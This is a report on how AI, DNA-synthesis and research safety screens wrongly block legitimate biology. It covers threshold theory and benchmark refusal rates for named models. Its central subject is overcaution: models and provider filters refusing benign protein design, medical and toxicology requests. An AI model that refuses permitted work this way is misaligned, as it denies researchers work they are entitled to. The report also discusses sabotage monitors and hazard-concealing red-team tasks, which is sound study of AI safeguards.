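# When Safety Screening Blocks Legitimate Science: False Positives, Thresholds, Appeals and Customer Verification

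## What topic-based screening is and what counts as a false positive

Topic-based screening flags scientific work by its subject, such as a pathogen, a toxin or a laboratory method, regardless of the work's purpose. Organisations use it to keep people who want to build biological or chemical weapons from getting knowledge and materials that could help them. Vaccine developers, toxicologists, doctors and students routinely work on the same subjects, so these screens also catch legitimate work. A false positive is legitimate work that a screen flags or blocks.

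Several kinds of organisation run topic-based screens. AI companies check the requests people send to their models and the models' answers. DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, check the sequences customers request. Universities, funders and government agencies review dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results or methods could also help someone cause harm.

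### The three settings

AI companies screen requests at two layers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents respond to biological research tasks, distinguishes between them. In a model refusal, the model itself declines the request. A provider filter is a classifier, an automated system that sorts content into categories, which the company runs alongside the model. The filter can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered, often before the model has begun to reason about it. In most of the tested configurations, filters accounted for more refusals than the models did.

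DNA companies check orders for "sequences of concern", genetic sequences that trigger review when a customer orders them. ASPR, the preparedness agency within the US health department, applies the term to every sequence that contributes to pathogenicity or toxicity, whether or not regulators list the organism it comes from. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 applies screening to orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers to federally funded life scientists will have to send orders to a government-verified screener, check who the customer is, and report flagged orders to federal authorities.

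In research oversight, a committee or an official usually reads each proposal, and the rules may depend on who is involved as well as on the topic. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a federal research policy that allows scientists to develop computational models capable of designing new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as a country of concern.

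Wintermute and colleagues treat model refusals, DNA screening, institutional oversight and the practical difficulty of making a weapon as layers of one defence. How much any one layer should block depends partly on the others, because someone who gets a dangerous request past an AI filter may still have to order DNA and do laboratory work to produce a pathogen. Each layer can also delay legitimate researchers, and those delays add up.

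### The steps that the settings share

Screening gives a score to each item, such as a prompt, a DNA order or a research proposal. The score may be a classifier's estimate of danger, a measure of how closely an ordered DNA sequence matches a known hazardous one, or a reviewer's judgement. The organisation sets a threshold in advance and passes items that score below it. If an item scores above the threshold, the organisation reviews it more closely, provides a weaker form of service, or blocks it.

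OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, describes a two-stage filter. A fast "topical classifier" flags conversations that touch on biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. A second, reasoning model then places the flagged content in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the response if it belongs to a high-risk class. The first stage can therefore use little compute and be over-inclusive, since a flag has little effect on the user unless the second model also classifies the content as high-risk. Subject still matters at the second stage, because OpenAI's policy restricts help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier, with exceptions for organisations it has vetted.

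Screening can lead to several outcomes between passing a request and blocking it. The company can send a flagged request to a less capable model, known as a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5 go to the weaker Claude Opus 5. The model can also give a partial answer. OpenAI argued in its system card for GPT-5 that a yes-or-no refusal suits biology badly, because a model can often answer safely at a high level where a detailed answer would be dangerous. It therefore trained the model to judge the safety of its output instead of guessing the user's intent. Companies can also act on the user's account, with extra monitoring, tighter filters, suspension or a ban. OpenAI calls such enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where so much work is dual-use. A count of flagged items doesn't distinguish between these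 outcomes, although a student who gets a slightly worse answer has lost far less than a laboratory that loses its account.

### Measuring the errors

Every screened item is either harmful or legitimate, and the screen either flags it or passes it, which gives four possible results. The table shows the number of requests with each result for 10,000 imaginary requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful (100) | Legitimate (9,900) |
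|---|---|---|
| **Screen flags it** | True positive: 83 | False positive: 465 |
| **Screen passes it** | False negative: 17 | True negative: 9,435 |

The figure of 100 is an assumption, but the error rates come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, which tested GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards on *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous and benign biology questions. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones.

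Three measures follow from the table:

- The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the screen flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), here 83 ÷ 100, or 83%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the screen flags: false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), here 465 ÷ 9,900, or 4.7%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), here 83 ÷ 548, or about 15%.

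The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse, and they can give opposite impressions of the same screen. This screen wrongly flags fewer than one in twenty legitimate requests, yet about 85% of the requests it flags are legitimate. This happens because the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is only 1%. Even a small error rate among the 9,900 legitimate requests produces far more flags than the 100 harmful requests can.

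An organisation that lowers its threshold catches more harmful items but also more legitimate ones. SecureBio's results for two models fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of dangerous requests, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. A better classifier can at least partly avoid this trade-off because it separates harmful items from legitimate ones more cleanly at any threshold. *BioTIER*, which covers 52 models, concludes that more refusals in high-risk areas need not mean more refusals across biology as a whole.

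SecureBio counted outright blocks as refusals, along with answers that a panel of models judged to be empty of substance, so the 4.7% includes evasive replies. "Harmful" in such a test means that an expert thought a model should refuse the question. The expert judges only the question's content, because no real user is asking it and there are no intentions to assess.

### Classifier error and deliberate over-block

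Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on the standard used to judge it. If the standard is the organisation's own policy, a flag is wrong when the policy allowed the item, and this is called a classifier error. If the standard is the purpose of the work, any flag on legitimate work is wrong, even when the policy required blocking it. A flag of that last kind is a deliberate over-block, because whoever wrote the policy chose to cover benign work as well.

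Anthropic illustrates its biology policy with a diagram of four bands: clearly benign content, a safety margin, dual-use content and clearly harmful content. The company blocks material in the safety margin "out of an abundance of caution", even though it is "very likely benign". It deliberately blocked almost all biology when Fable 5 launched, then moved the boundary in August 2026 so that many more benign requests pass.

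The same post uses "false positive" in both senses. It defines the term as a classifier firing on "out-of-scope content", which is an error under the company's policy. Its conclusion also applies the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which the company blocks on purpose. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of a later model, describes false positives as cases "where the system flags benign content" and doesn't mention scope. A claim that false positives have fallen by some percentage is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind fell.

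The gap between the standards is even wider for dual-use work. A drug developer who asks an ordinary professional question about toxicology is doing legitimate work, but Fable 5 passes the question to the weaker model. Anthropic's definition doesn't count this as a false positive, because dual-use content is in scope, but the effect on the drug developer is the same as that of an error. Anthropic acknowledges that even after the August revision, Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

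More precise rules, more training examples and a second stage of reasoning reduce classifier error by helping a screen follow its policy. They don't remove deliberate over-blocks, because even a perfect classifier would still block legitimate work that falls within the policy's safety margin. To remove those, the organisation has to change the policy by narrowing the margin, allowing a category of work it used to stop, or exempting some users based on who they are.

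The remedies affect each other. The margin exists partly because the classifier is imprecise near the boundary, so a more precise classifier allows a narrower margin. Anthropic's August revision combined the two remedies. Staff rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, exempting benign uses in detail, and then retrained it.

The causes of a refusal are hard to tell apart from outside. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on eight sets of medical and biological questions soon after its launch. On the affected sets, it refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of items, including exam questions for medical students and routine descriptions of rare diseases. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier was firing far outside its published scope or the refusals came from a safeguard that Anthropic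 had not described. Anthropic later said it had meant to block almost all biology, which makes deliberate policy the likelier explanation for much of what they found, but probably not all of it. In one set, the model answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and refused the other, which is hard to explain as the result of a policy.

A better test cannot determine how wide a margin should be. Wintermute and colleagues describe the acceptable level of dual-use risk as a sliding scale that depends on values and governance, and they argue that an assistant open to everyone should not have to meet the same standard as a platform for verified scientists. They therefore do not claim that an ideal system would never refuse their legitimate tasks.

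### Why subject is a poor guide to purpose

Harmful and beneficial projects often deal with the same subjects, so even a precise classifier may need margins. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In both cases the medical benefit depends on the step that looks dangerous, and a request for help with that step alone gives a filter little evidence of its purpose.

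People with bad intentions can also exploit this ambiguity by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research, as Anthropic points out. Topic-based screening can therefore block legitimate work and miss dangerous work at the same time. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. One of their legitimate tasks resembles the early stages of antivenom development, and it risks a refusal because it has to mention a toxin. The systems also missed many of the hazards that the wording did not reveal.

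For DNA orders, the equivalent shortcut is to screen by the name of the organism. Screening against a list of regulated organisms flags a harmless gene from a listed virus but misses a harmful gene from an unlisted one. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) asked the US government to move the definition of a sequence of concern beyond such lists and towards the hazard of the sequence itself. That would remove many crude classifier errors, but it would not reveal a customer's purpose, since a vaccine laboratory may need a sequence that does contribute to disease.

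A screener can judge the purpose of a request only by knowing something about the person asking. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a review process for a biology model open only to approved organisations. Reviewers consider an activity's apparent purpose as well as its risk. They can compare a customer's activity with the use OpenAI approved, which they could not do for a request from a stranger.

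### What false positives cost

The most immediate harm from a false positive is lost time, and OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Some projects end altogether. A scientist may drop work that needs repeated approvals, and Wintermute and colleagues note that when an AI agent carries out a long task, one refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. Where screening triggers a fallback instead of a refusal, the researcher continues with a worse tool.

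Some researchers move to less guarded tools, which are easy to find. *BioSecBench-Refusal* reports that systems refused between 7% and 74% of its legitimate tasks, and those that refused the fewest also tended to refuse the fewest dangerous ones. Access becomes unequal when vetted institutions get relief, as in OpenAI's programme for select customers with service agreements, while small laboratories and independent scientists remain subject to the general filter. Researchers who have watched a safeguard stop ordinary work also lose trust in it and have less reason to take the next flag seriously.

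## Theory: how a threshold follows from base rates and costs

No threshold prevents both wrongful blocks and missed harmful requests, so whoever sets one has to decide how many wrongful blocks to accept to avoid one miss. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, turns that judgement into a threshold, based on how likely a request is to be harmful and how much harm each kind of error does.

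### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a screen estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a legitimate request and C_FN the expected cost of letting a harmful one through. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

- Blocking is an error only if the request is legitimate, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
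- Passing is an error only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

The provider should block when passing has the higher expected cost, that is, when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP. Rearranging for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a wrong block, the threshold falls to 1%, and the provider should block requests that are almost certainly legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for machine learning and gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment even though it is probably genuine. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong.

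The rule also works in reverse, because any threshold implies a ratio between the two costs. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) compares two thresholds for breast cancer screening. If radiologists act when the chance of cancer exceeds 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and raise false alarms for 20 of every 100 healthy women. At 2%, they find 95 cancers and raise 50 false alarms. By the expected-cost rule, the 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, and the 2% threshold implies that it is 49 times as costly.

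An AI company that picks a threshold commits to some cost ratio, even if it has never estimated its costs. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, make the same point about airport security officials and call the acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment". *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies filters that keep malicious documents out of an AI system's search results, treats the ratio as a "governance input" to be set for each deployment.

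Elkan also warns that all costs must use the same baseline. One well-known loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps its money in both cases. For a screen, C_FN must measure how much more harm results from passing a harmful request than from blocking it. If the person would have done the same damage despite the block, C_FN is zero. C_FP likewise covers only the research that the block delays or stops.

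### The rule as a likelihood ratio

The rule needs the probability of harm among real requests, which may differ greatly from a classifier's score. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate examples, and the classifier gives a request a 99% chance of being harmful. If only one real request in 100,000 is harmful, Elkan's correction for the change in base rate reduces that 99% to about 0.1%. The correction assumes that each class of request, harmful or legitimate, looks the same in use as it did in training.

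A likelihood ratio separates the evidence from the base rate. It measures how many times more often a given score occurs among harmful requests than among legitimate ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a request is harmful equal the odds before screening multiplied by this ratio. Combining the theorem with the expected-cost rule gives the likelihood ratio that a request must exceed before the provider should block it:

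likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (number of legitimate requests / number of harmful requests)

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar during the Second World War, uses the same formula. Scurich and colleagues apply it to deciding which airline passengers can have quicker security checks. Under this formula, making harm ten times rarer has the same effect as making a miss ten times less serious. Customer verification matters because a provider can assume a lower base rate for users it has vetted, and so demand stronger evidence before blocking them.

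### A million biology requests

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its screen blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. That is 9 or 10 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about 0.2% of the blocked requests are harmful (the screen's positive predictive value).

A flag is strong evidence all the same. It is 190 times more common among harmful requests than among legitimate ones (95% ÷ 0.5%).

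The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so if a miss is 100,000 times as bad, the required likelihood ratio is about 1, and the provider should block any request that looks even slightly more like a harmful one than a legitimate one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the required ratio is about 100. The screen makes about 526 wrong blocks for each harmful request it catches, so blocking everything it flags is better than blocking nothing only if a miss is more than 526 times as bad as a wrong block.

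The figure of 190 is an average over all flagged requests, and the evidence is weaker for those just above the threshold. A provider should therefore set the threshold by the likelihood ratio at the borderline score. The table shows the best threshold if scores for harmful and legitimate requests follow two bell curves of equal width, a standard simplifying assumption. Signal detection theory measures accuracy as the distance between the two curves' centres in standard deviations, called d′ ("d-prime"). The screen in the example has a d′ of about 4.2. Scurich and colleagues report that common diagnostic tests usually have values between 1 and 2, so the table also includes a less accurate screen with a d′ of 2.

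| Cost of a miss, in wrong blocks | Required likelihood ratio | Accurate screen (d′ = 4.2): legitimate requests blocked / harmful requests caught | Less accurate screen (d′ = 2): legitimate requests blocked / harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 680 / 8.5 of 10 | 480 / 1.0 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 17,400 / 9.8 of 10 | 158,700 / 8.4 of 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 58,800 / 10.0 of 10 | 560,100 / 9.8 of 10 |

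At a cost ratio of 1,000, the original 0.5% false positive rate is too high, and the provider should raise its threshold even though this means missing one more harmful request. Accuracy matters at least as much as the threshold. At a ratio of 100,000, the more accurate screen blocks about a ninth as many legitimate requests as the less accurate one and still catches more harmful ones.

Security engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that same false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are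 real drops only to 58%. When harm is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

When misconduct is rare, an AI monitor needs a very low false positive rate for most of its flags to be correct. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones. At those rates, if 1% of cases involved sabotage, only 1.6% of flags would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that try to predict an AI model's unethical actions. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of those actions and at least 70% of its flags are correct, assuming a base rate of 8%. A monitor that misses 25% can meet that standard with a false positive rate of 2.8%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it would need a false positive rate of about 3 in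 a million.

False alarms also wear down the people who handle them. Axelsson cites studies of industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Staff who review an automatic filter's flags or hear appeals may lose faith in the same way, which would make them more likely to approve the rare harmful case.

### Review as a third option

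The rule so far allows only two responses, pass or block. Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient and doing nothing, but they can also order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for this situation. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat if it is above the upper one, and test if it lies between them.

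A provider can do the same by reviewing uncertain requests. Let C_A be the cost of a review, including the delay to the user, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Review has a lower expected cost than passing a request when p > C_A / C_FN, and a lower expected cost than blocking it when p < 1 − C_A / C_FP.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong blocks and a review is a tenth as bad as one wrong block. The provider should review every request with a probability of harm between 0.01% and 90%. If it could only pass or block, it would block everything above 0.1%. The average flagged request in the earlier example has a probability of about 0.2%, far below the 90% that justifies a block without review. Reviewing all 5,000 or so flagged requests would be about as bad as 500 wrong blocks, compared with about 5,000 for blocking them automatically.

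In practice reviewers make mistakes, and a slow review can be nearly as bad for the user as a refusal. If C_A is as large as C_FP, review is never better than blocking. Human review therefore suits a DNA order, which takes days to fill anyway, better than a chat in which the user expects an answer within seconds. An AI company can reduce the delay by using a second model as the reviewer, as OpenAI does in its two-stage filter.

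The threshold also depends on how severe the response is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists ways to intervene without blocking, such as giving the model extra instructions or having another model remove harmful content from the answer. These burden legitimate users less than a refusal does, which justifies using them at a lower probability of harm. But they may also prevent less harm, which raises the threshold again. Swets and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker with several possible actions can set a separate threshold for each.

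### How errors add up over many steps

A filter may check every step of an AI agent's long task, and a single wrong block can end the task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines a monitor's false alarm risk as the probability of at least one alarm during a safe sequence.

Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1% of legitimate steps and its errors are independent. A legitimate 50-step task then finishes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the filter stops about 39% of such tasks. To stop only 1% of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.02% per step.

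Errors are unlikely to be independent, because the steps of one project share a subject and a vocabulary. If the filter always makes the same decision on every step of a task, a 1% error rate per step stops only 1% of tasks. With partial correlation, the figure is usually between 1% and 39%, but the damage is more concentrated. For example, a filter that wrongly blocks half of all steps in 2% of projects and none in the rest has an average error rate of 1%. It would stop only about 2% of 50-step tasks, but researchers on the affected projects could almost never finish one, however often they retried. A provider that looked only at the average error rate per request would miss this.

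Repeated checks also give the filter more chances to catch a harmful task. If it had an independent 10% chance of detecting harm at each step, it would catch more than 99% of harmful 50-step tasks. A provider could then demand stronger evidence at each step without losing much protection overall. This works only if the hazard is visible in the steps. In many of the test cases that Wintermute and colleagues wrote, it was hidden in attached data.

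### Youden's J

Youden's J summarizes a screen's performance in a single score, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect screen scores 1. A screen that flags harmful and legitimate requests equally often scores 0, so a model can't get a high J by refusing everything, as it can with a simple refusal rate. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to protein design requests, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Both refused every dual-use prompt, but the later version refused far more benign ones, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

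J gives equal weight to one percentage point of either rate. This assumes that the required likelihood ratio is 1, which is correct only if a miss is as many times worse than a wrong block as there are legitimate requests per harmful one. In the example of a million requests, choosing the threshold with the highest J means treating a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the same method would treat a miss as ten times worse than before, even though it would do the same harm.

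The example screen has a J of 0.945. A screen that caught 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones would have a slightly better J of 0.95. But per million requests, it would block about 35,000 more legitimate ones and catch, on average, only 0.4 more harmful ones. The switch is worthwhile only if missing one harmful request does more harm than wrongly blocking 87,500 legitimate ones.

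J also depends on which requests the testers decide should be refused. Weidener and colleagues calculated it first with their dual-use prompts as the positive cases and then with a separate set of explicitly harmful prompts. The model Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.064 by the first method and 0.889 by the second. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing one counts as a success in the first calculation but may be a false positive if requests are judged by their purpose.

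### Can a miss outweigh any number of wrong blocks?

The case for very low thresholds is that a miss might contribute to a pandemic, while a wrong block might waste an hour. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make an epidemic virus and plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further safeguards. Righetti puts the expected extra loss at about 12,000 deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion.

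These figures support the case for caution. If a wrong block costs $100 of a scientist's time, $100 billion equals the cost of a billion wrong blocks a year. A filter that prevented only 1% of the extra loss would offset the cost of ten million wrong blocks a year.

The figures don't support the claim that a miss outweighs any number of wrong blocks. If C_FN were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and a provider would have to refuse every request with any chance of contributing to harm, so it could hardly offer a scientific model. Even Anthropic, which initially blocked almost all biology on Fable 5, later narrowed the block. Someone who thinks expected deaths understate the harm of a pandemic, for instance because the damage is irreversible, can set C_FN higher, but it still has to be finite.

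Blocking research can also lead to deaths. A medicine that saves 100,000 lives a year saves about 270 a day, so a six-week delay would lead to roughly as many deaths as Righetti's estimate of the extra annual risk. Counting only scientists' lost hours would miss such a delay. As defenders of low thresholds can point out, researchers who are refused can often find another tool or do the work by hand, so a single refusal almost never delays a medicine. A single harmful answer also almost never causes a pandemic. The expected losses from refusals and from harmful answers are both averages dominated by rare, very large losses, and a fair comparison has to include those on both sides. Righetti estimates the risk from misuse and leaves decisions about safeguards, including how to weigh their drawbacks, to others.

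Even the estimates of misuse are highly uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths with more capable AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The required likelihood ratio is inversely proportional to the cost of a miss, so it is uncertain by the same factor of about 250. The base rate is uncertain too. Righetti estimates that only 0.02 to 0.3 in every million capable people would try to make such a virus in a given year, which suggests that determined attackers are extremely rare among users. But one attacker might send many requests, so this figure can't be used directly as the base rate.

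### When the same help is available elsewhere

A block prevents harm only to the extent that it makes an attack less likely to succeed, so the expected cost of a miss is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by how much the answer raises the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack would kill 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate for one that grows into an epidemic, and an answer raises the chance of success by one in ten million. The expected loss is a quarter of a life. Using the value per life implied by Righetti's figures and $100 for a wrong block, a miss costs as much as about 21,000 wrong blocks, and the required likelihood ratio in the earlier example is about 5. If the attacker could get 90% of the benefit elsewhere, the required ratio would rise to about 48.

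Sceptics have argued that most of this help is available elsewhere. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence at the time didn't support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, and it called for analysis of the whole chain of steps from an idea to a usable weapon. Later results have weakened its conclusion about what models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reported that by April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts and experienced forecasters in the study had not expected this until after 2030. Analysis of the whole chain is still needed, because a model's test score doesn't show how much one answer changes an attacker's chance of success.

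Ordinary web search is a weaker substitute for AI help than it may seem. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds to the claim that terrorists could find the same information by searching. It treats building a weapon as a matter of difficulty, which AI can reduce without making the impossible possible. A filter that restores some of that difficulty prevents some harm even if all the facts are public.

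Other AI models are closer substitutes. Three of the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused only about 1% of the prompts written to be clearly harmful. A strict filter on one company's model does little against an attacker who can switch to an equally capable model without one. But legitimate researchers can switch too, so wrongly blocking them does less harm. If both groups can switch equally easily, the harm from missed attackers and the harm from wrong blocks shrink by the same proportion, and the threshold stays the same. Availability elsewhere justifies a higher threshold only when attackers can switch more easily than researchers, for example because a university or company restricts its scientists to approved tools.

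Each provider's best threshold also depends on what the others do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep frontier models' weights private and make the models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated the combined effect of these measures, not the effect of a single company's filter. A provider acting alone might reasonably conclude that its filter prevents little and raise its threshold, but if every provider did so, all their models would be easier for attackers to misuse.

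## Benchmark experiments: how often AI models refuse legitimate biology

Applying the threshold rule requires a false positive rate, and many published rates for AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts that researchers give to many models. These benchmarks first covered everyday subjects. XSTest used 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench used 80,000 prompts and found that models that reject more harmful requests also tend to reject more harmless ones.

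Three groups published biology benchmarks in 2026, and their main findings conflict. Weidener and colleagues found that several leading models refuse between a third and three-quarters of harmless protein design requests. Wintermute and colleagues found that the strictest AI agents refuse most of the group's tasks based on published research. But SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode". Much of the conflict comes from which requests each group chose and which it counted as legitimate.

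### Protein design prompts in RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues designed *RefusalBench* to separate the effect of a task from the effect of the organism involved. They took 47 protein design tasks and wrote each in three versions with different target proteins, which gave 141 prompts:

- The benign version concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- The borderline version concerns a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
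- The dual-use version concerns a toxin, or a protein from an organism that the US government regulates as a select agent or that laboratories handle at biosafety level 4.

One task is to plan the design of a protein that binds tightly to either a human growth factor receptor (the benign version) or a bacterial toxin (the dual-use version).

The researchers sent every prompt to 19 models five times, and a panel of other AI models classified the answers. They also wrote a control set of 15 explicit requests for help making something more harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. The table shows how often seven of the models refused. Youden's J is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate.

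| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Control set | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 |
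| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.004 |

Six of the 19 models refused more than 30% of the benign prompts, and the other 13 refused 6% or less. Mistral Large 3 answered almost everything, including the explicitly harmful prompts in the control set, so its low false positive rate reflects weak safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused similarly few benign prompts but refused nearly all of the control set.

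The fall in J from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 came entirely from new false positives. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The benchmark contains no disguised requests or attempts to trick the model, so it can't show whether the stricter version handles those better.

Refusals depended on the method as well as the organism. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict its structure, 34% of requests to design something that binds to it, and 84% of enzyme design requests. Of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, 2,218 cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this pattern fits a small set of stock refusals better than case-by-case reasoning. They treat the results as a measure of Anthropic's whole service, including any filters around the model.

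The benchmark's main weakness is that the researchers defined its true positives by organism or toxin and deliberately kept a legitimate research context in those prompts. A model can therefore get a perfect J only by refusing requests that describe legitimate research.

Judging the prompts by purpose changes the ranking. If all 141 prompts count as legitimate and only the control set counts as harmful, the false positive rate is 75.0% for Opus 4.6, 46.3% for Grok 4.20 and 7.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok has the highest J by the published method, but on this count it scores 0.54 and Gemini scores 0.88. Gemini's advantage is smaller in practice, because 64% of its answers to dual-use prompts were only partial. Across all 19 models, 20% of responses to benign prompts were refusals, or 38% if hedged and incomplete answers are included.

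Refusal rates also depend on the instructions a model receives before the user's request. Weidener and colleagues used a neutral instruction to act as a computational biology assistant. When they tried four other wordings on 36 of the prompts, refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models they retested, but by 27 to 87 points for the three other companies' models.

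### Long tasks with data files in BioSecBench-Refusal

Wintermute and colleagues tested agents, which work through a task in many steps by opening files and running programs. A team of 14 specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, each linked to a published study in which the analysis would have been relevant. They also wrote 46 "red-team" tasks, fictional requests that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. The agent usually has to analyse an attached file, such as a protein sequence, to recognise the hazard.

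The researchers ran ten models in 16 configurations. Each configuration paired a model with a harness, the software that gives the model access to files and tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous (red-team) tasks. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

The test's design made this result more likely, so it is weaker evidence against the filters than it seems. The routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the red-team tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words. The result doesn't show that filters stop more legitimate requests than harmful ones in general, since some people with harmful aims will state them openly.

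Configurations that refused more of one kind of task also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to a shared sensitivity to technical language. Provider filters caused most refusals. OpenAI's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%.

To test whether models would do better if they could think about a request before a filter blocked it, the researchers asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they did the work, even though the stricter scoring rule also required them to identify a relevant type of risk. The researchers call the estimates preliminary because filters still blocked many runs.

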